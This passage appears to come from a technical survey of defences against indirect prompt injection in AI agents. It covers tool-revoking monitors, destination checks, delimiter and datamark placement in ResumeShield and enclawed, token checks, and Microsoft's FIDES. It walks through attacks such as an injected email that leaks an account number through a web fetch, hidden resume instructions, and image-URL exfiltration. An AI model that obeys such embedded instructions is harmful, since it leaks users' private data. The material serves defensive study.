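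The paper considers an agent that plans from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. A trusted program carries out the plan, and another program, the monitor, allows or denies every tool call. In one example, Alice asks the agent to look up her account number and summarize an email. The plan doesn't include fetching a web page, but the agent has a tool that can. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. If the model follows it, the attacker learns the number from the web request.

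The solution is called a fence. Let C be the set of tools the agent may use, and R the set of tools an injection might call. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor changes C to

C \ R

which means that it removes every tool in R. An injection can take effect only after the model has read it, and by then the monitor denies the call. Here, R contains the fetching tool, so the model may try to fetch the address but the request never goes out. The summary doesn't need that tool, so Alice still gets it.

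If the agent reads the email before revoking the tool, an injected call can go out in between. In an example from the paper, even revoking the tool before the agent reads a new secret is too late, because the injection can already send private data from an earlier session.

### What the proof guarantees

Useful agents sometimes disclose information on purpose. For example, Alice might want her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The paper therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. An injection causes a leak only if it lets the attacker tell apart secrets that the reference agent would never let them tell apart.

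In simplified notation, let Obs(a, s) be what the attacker sees when they supply text a and the secret is s, and let Obs′ be the same for the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever

Obs(a, s₁) ≠ Obs(a, s₂)

there is some text b for which

Obs′(b, s₁) ≠ Obs′(b, s₂)

The definition can be too generous because the attacker's text in the reference run may differ from the text in the real run. Suppose the planned task is to tell an outsider whether their guess at a code is right. An agent that an injection causes to reveal the entire code would still count as secure, because for any two codes, some guess would have told them apart. The fence gives a stronger guarantee, because its proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent in which the attacker supplies the same text and sees the same calls.

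The guarantee holds for any plan and for very general models of when and how the language model obeys. It also depends on several assumptions:

- A trusted program fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted text, and the language model can't change it.
- Each injection causes one tool call, and that tool is in R.
- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
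- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't see denied calls and doesn't learn anything from timing.
- Nothing gives the revoked tools back later.

The first assumption excludes many current agents, which choose each step after reading the result of the last one. The theorem also covers only information leaks, not injections that make the agent do something harmful without revealing anything, although a fence would block the harmful tool call if the tool were in R.

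Spotlighting works with any agent that can read a system prompt and leaves every tool available, but its security depends on the model not following instructions in the marked text. The paper takes a similar view of sanitizers, which are programs that remove instructions from untrusted text. The agent is secure if the model never interprets any of the cleaned text as an instruction, but a developer has to establish that separately.

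A fence doesn't rely on a marker in the prompt, so a normalizer or tokenizer can't erase it, but it does need a correct record of which sources are untrusted. For example, if a developer treated a calendar as trusted even though outsiders can send it invitations, the tools would stay available after an attacker's text arrived.

### The cost of a fence

If the fence revokes the sending tool, an agent can't reply to an email after reading it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. Even a monitor that denied every call would pass the test, so developers have to measure separately how many tasks the agent can still complete.

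When the model processes a series of emails, the monitor can safely restore the tools before each new email only if the model starts a new session without the earlier text. If the previous email remains in the model's context, an injection in it can make the model use the restored tools.

User approval can also keep a tool available, but it has to cover the exact call. If Alice approves the sending tool in general, an injected call can use up that approval to send her private data, and the monitor then blocks her own reply. If she approves the exact message, an injected call gets through only if it sends that same message. The paper proves that exact approval prevents leaks through the content and order of messages, provided that injections call only the sending tool and the model eventually stops following them. An attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether the private data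 matches the approved reply.

Lim and colleagues describe a restriction for agents that have no fixed plan. Before an agent sends an email or payment, their program checks the destination. It normally allows the destination if the user named it, or if a read-only tool returned it in a field meant for identities, such as an email's sender. An address that appears only in the body of an email fails this check. Further rules and a second language model can approve some of the actions that fail, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes.

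The program reads these fields before any software turns them into text for the model, so the check treats a forged sender inside an email body as part of the body, even if the model processes it as the real sender. This addresses part of the problem that Choi and colleagues found, but it protects only the destination of an action.

With AgentDojo's standard attack, no injection succeeded in any of the 12 combinations of model and task group. The agents completed 47.4% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 41.7% with no defence. The full system had an advantage in this test because one of its rules removes text in the format of the benchmark's standard injection. But the destination check still blocked every attack on Qwen3-8B when the researchers turned this rule off. When they replayed the injections PISmith had written, 0.6% succeeded.

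The check doesn't stop an injection from putting false statements in a summary or adding the attacker's text to an email for a legitimate recipient. Lim and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on the rules and the second language model to future work.

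## Placing and testing markers so that they reach the model

Markers give uneven protection even when they arrive intact, but they cost little, and most of the ways to lose them have the same remedy, which is to add them after every other change to the text. No single published design covers the whole route from a fetched page to token numbers. Several of them together support this order:

1. Convert the untrusted text to plain text, then clean and normalize it. These steps can delete markers or create new ones, so they have to finish first.
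2. Remove anything in the text that matches the marker. Doing this before normalization would repeat the mistake in MITRE's CWE-180, because normalization can produce new copies.
3. Add the marker while assembling the prompt. Chunking and retrieval are over by then, so every passage gets its own marker.
4. Change no text after that.
5. Tokenize the trusted and untrusted parts separately, and pass on the token numbers instead of text. Otherwise, a role marker spelled out on the page can become a reserved token.

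The third step works only if the program still has a record of where each passage came from. StruQ's front end also filters the data just before joining it to the instruction. Zhan and colleagues recommend the fifth step. The fourth step is an inference from the damage that later software can do.

### ResumeShield

Some employers use language models to screen job applications, which gives applicants a reason to hide instructions in their resumes. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real resumes that found hidden injections in around 1% of them.

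ResumeShield follows the first three steps. It keeps only the text that a browser would display, then deletes invisible format characters and converts look-alike letters to Latin ones. Next, it searches for instructions addressed to the screener and replaces each with a visible note, so a reviewer can see where it removed something. It strips any copies of its own delimiters only after these steps, then puts the text between `<<<BEGIN_CANDIDATE_DATA>>>` and `<<<END_CANDIDATE_DATA>>>`. The system prompt describes this block as untrusted and forbids the model to follow instructions in it.

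If the program stripped the delimiters before the clean-up, it would miss any copy with an invisible character inside, and the clean-up would then turn that copy into an exact match. The printed algorithm strips the delimiters in a single step. A developer should repeat that step until the text stops changing, as StruQ does, or replace each copy with a visible note.

Further processing could easily corrupt ResumeShield's delimiters. An HTML parser run on the finished prompt would treat the words in each delimiter as a tag name and reduce both delimiters to `<<>>`, making the beginning and end indistinguishable. Lower-casing the prompt would change every letter in the delimiters.

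Barach tested the program on 104 synthetic resumes, 72 of which contained injections. Half of the injections used well-known phrasings and half used paraphrases meant to evade the filter. An attack counted as successful if the screener obeyed it, if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict improved to the best category.

| Configuration | Successful attacks (of 72) |
|---|---|
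| No defence | 72 |
| Instruction redaction only | 44 |
| Removal of hidden markup only | 24 |
| All filters, no delimiters | 12 |
| Delimiters only | 0 |
| Filters and delimiters | 0 |

The screener was a simple program that followed instructions outside the delimiters and ignored any inside them, so intact delimiters could not fail. The zeros are therefore not evidence about real models. Barach acknowledges this and expects delimiters to work only partially with a real model.

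Judging by the table, losing the delimiters in the simulation would raise the number of successful attacks from zero to 72 in a pipeline that relied on them alone, and to 12 in one that also filtered the text. Barach attributes those 12 to paraphrases that the filter didn't recognize.

A separate detector flagged 68 of the 72 injected resumes and none of the clean ones. The four it missed contained paraphrased instructions that a recruiter could see. This detector examines the document before cleaning because it collects evidence for human reviewers. A detector that decides what may reach the model should examine the same text the model receives, since a later change to the text could produce an instruction the detector never examined.

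Cleaning took about 0.15 milliseconds per resume, and the delimiters and their description added about 55 tokens, so an employer has little reason to skip either. Damage to names may be a bigger problem, since converting look-alike letters could turn a name written in Cyrillic into a mix of two alphabets.

### Removing invisible characters before adding one

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, presents a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects language models to chat apps. Its routine for untrusted text has five steps:

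1. Replace control characters, except tabs, with U+FFFD, the visible error character.
2. Remove characters that control the direction of text.
3. Remove zero-width characters.
4. Put the visible label [USER-CONTENT] before any line that begins with a role name and a colon.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that the line can't close a code block that the program has put around the text.

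The third step removes an outsider's invisible characters, and the fifth adds one of the program's own. Let Z be the removal and F the insertion. Enclawed computes F(Z(x)), so the inserted characters stay in the text. In the opposite order,

Z(F(x)) = Z(x)

The removal would delete the character the program had just inserted, and the backticks could close the code block again. The equation for erasure covers this case, with the inserted character as the marker. The third step also has to come before the fourth, because a role name with an invisible character inside it wouldn't match.

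The inserted character remains only until another program removes zero-width characters. ResumeShield's clean-up would remove it, so a developer who ran that clean-up after enclawed's routine would lose this protection without seeing any change in the text.

The published order also seems to contain a mistake. The first step replaces control characters, including the line feed that ends each line. A page of many lines would become a single line, and the last two steps could then act only on its beginning. The mistake may be in the description. The project's 356 tests all pass, so either the code keeps line feeds or the tests don't check those steps on a document with several lines. The tests cover the software's behavior, and Metere gives no attack success rates for a model.

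### Defences that rewrite the text

Some defences change untrusted text to disrupt injections, which can also disrupt markers. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested two that were originally designed to prevent jailbreaks in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. In paraphrasing, a language model rewords the text before the main model uses it. Re-tokenizing breaks rare words into smaller tokens and leaves common words whole.

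The researchers scored how well GPT-4 carried out the injected task, from 0 to 1. Averaged over the seven kinds of user task, the score was 0.75 with no defence, 0.21 with paraphrasing, 0.41 with re-tokenizing and 0.48 with delimiters. Paraphrasing also did the most harm to ordinary tasks, lowering average performance by 0.14, compared with 0.08 for delimiters and 0.06 for re-tokenizing. It cut accuracy at detecting hate speech from 79% to 50%, perhaps because rewording softened the posts. GPT-4 is now old, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

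Paraphrasing a page can erase markers already in the text. If a developer datamarks the page by replacing its spaces with carets, the paraphrasing model will probably put ordinary spaces back. It might also drop a delimiter or decode base64. Adding the marker after paraphrasing avoids this. The paraphrase still needs a marker, because the model that wrote it may have copied an injection from the page or obeyed one.

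Re-tokenizing is harder to schedule because it happens at the last stage. It breaks up rare strings, such as random delimiters. Re-tokenizing a whole prompt could also split a reserved token into ordinary ones, which would remove the vector that a trained delimiter depends on. A program can avoid both problems by re-tokenizing only the page and encoding the delimiters with the trusted text around the page. Datamarks are inside the page, but re-tokenizing can't split a caret used as a datamark because it is a single byte.

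Liu and colleagues tested each defence separately. These conflicts are therefore inferences from how the methods work, not measured results.

### Checking the tokens that arrive

A team can test its system by sending a harmless marked document through the whole pipeline and comparing the token numbers that reach the model with those it expects. These numbers are easy to get when the team runs the model on its own servers. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that, since version 0.10.2, the vLLM model-serving software has had an option, return_token_ids, that can return the prompt's token numbers after the chat template has run.

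LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes an automatic check in Miles, a program for training agents. Training can become unstable if the trainer processes different tokens from those the model used, so Miles compares the actual token sequence with the one the chat template should produce. It first confirms that the reserved tokens at message boundaries match, then decodes the tokens between them and compares the resulting text.

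Miles doesn't require every token number to match, because the same text can have several encodings. For example, a model might generate "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo", while the tokenizer would encode it as one token. Miles also allows differences in the model's own messages, which other software often reformats. Any other difference counts as a bug, and LMSYS blocks the code change that caused it.

Before running each prompt in their experiment, Zhan and colleagues confirmed that its tokens decoded to the intended text, that the untrusted part contained reserved tokens only when it was supposed to, and that the rest of the prompt was the same under each encoding. They conclude that developers should judge defences by the token numbers that reach the model.

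LMSYS designed its check for training, and Zhan and colleagues designed theirs for an experiment. Using these checks to protect a product's markers is based on engineering inference, as are the test document and procedures below.

To test datamarking, the team could use a document with 199 spaces, which should reach the model as exactly 199 carets. If no carets arrive, the pipeline has erased them, or altered them if there are hyphens in their place. More than 199 carets would mean that some came from the document itself or from a later step. To test base64, the team can decode the text that arrives and compare it with the original.

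The test document should enter where real pages enter, because a test that begins at the marking step can't show whether the developer marked the page too early. It should be long enough to fill several chunks and include HTML tags, accents, emoji, question marks and some harmless copies of the marker, because a short English sentence could pass unchanged through filters that damage real pages.

A person should inspect the expected result once and save it. Miles generates its expected tokens from the same list of messages as the prompt, which is enough for training. But this comparison would not detect a marker that disappeared before the program created the messages. It would also pass if the tokenizer turned a forged role marker into a reserved token in both the prompt and the expected tokens, so a team also needs the check for reserved tokens in the untrusted part.

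For agents, the test should cover more than one turn. According to LMSYS, many systems rebuild the whole conversation from its messages on every call, and chat templates may trim spaces or reformat tool calls in the process. A delimiter that depends on a blank line could therefore match its description on one turn but not the next. The test should also check the role of each message, because some agent software puts terminal output in a user message.

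Most services that host models report the total number of tokens in a prompt, so a team can send the test document with and without marking and compare the counts. If the counts are the same, the markers have probably disappeared. A difference doesn't prove that the markers arrived intact.

### When to repeat the checks

Updates can change the tokens even if the team's own code stays the same. In a 2024 Hugging Face discussion, *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user found that one version of a Mistral model's tokenizer split a text into four tokens and another split the same text into eleven. One of them used an outdated rule for the first rough split. Hugging Face has since redesigned its tokenizer code (*Tokenization in Transformers v5*). vLLM also warns that different programs may use different chat templates for the same model.

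Some mistakes add tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that a program can duplicate reserved tokens, such as the one that starts a text, if it fills in the chat template and then tokenizes the result in a separate step with the default settings. A developer would find the duplicate only by checking the tokens.

Comparing one tokenizer with another is an established way to find such differences. *Align tokenizer with mistral-common*, by the Hugging Face employee Rocketknight1, proposed a correction to a Mistral tokenizer and included a script to test it against Mistral's own on a conversation of six harmless messages. A team could save a similar conversation that includes its markers and repeat the test after every change to the model, template or libraries.

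Barach's project runs its benchmark automatically when someone changes the code, and rejects the change unless the defence prevents at least 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The filters alone prevent 83.3%, so the benchmark would catch a change that removed the delimiters. But the simulated screener works on text, so the benchmark couldn't detect damage to the markers in the tokenizer. Metere's project also runs its tests every week, which is useful because outside software can change even when nobody edits the project.

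### Microsoft's other layers

Microsoft designs its products assuming that some injections will get past spotlighting. The table lists its main additional layers of defense and how losing spotlighting's markers would probably affect each.

| Layer | What it does | Effect of losing the markers |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Limits how the model should treat outside text | General warnings still apply, but rules about marked text no longer apply to anything |
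| Prompt Shields | Uses a classifier to look for injections | None if the program submits documents separately, but the check in Foundry needs its own document tags |
| Access controls | Limit which data the assistant can use | None |
| Blocked leaks | Prevent known ways of sending data out | None for the known methods |
| User approval | Requires a person to confirm an action | None, provided the person reads what they approve |
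| FIDES | Blocks tools according to labels stored outside the text | None if the labels are correct |

The first two layers only make a successful attack less likely. Controlling access and blocking ways to leak data can give firm guarantees, but only about specific outcomes. For example, Microsoft blocked one method after the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could leak data through an image's web address.

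Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also recommends monitoring agents for departures from their planned task, using critic agents to review inputs and outputs, and checking for risky sequences of tool calls. These defenses can work without markers, but a critic that is itself a language model could be misled by the same injection. Microsoft also advises giving agents few privileges, and only for as long as they need them. Its rule of thumb is that an attacker can use an injection to make an agent do anything the agent could do for its user.

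Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains how FIDES, an experimental part of its software for building agents, enforces such limits. FIDES labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is. Before a tool runs, FIDES takes the strictest labels from everything the agent has read. In Microsoft's example, an agent that has read a public bug report can't change files in the project, because the report is untrusted. If it has also read a private file, it can't post a public comment. These rules, like revoking tools after an untrusted read, apply even if the model obeys an injection.

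By default, FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the main model, which receives only a reference to it. A second model, with no tools, reads and summarizes the text. The main model therefore needs no markers around the original text, but the summary is still untrusted.

However, a developer can forget to label a source. FIDES currently treats any source without a label as trusted and public, so an unlabelled web page wouldn't restrict the agent's tools. Microsoft is considering making such sources untrusted by default.
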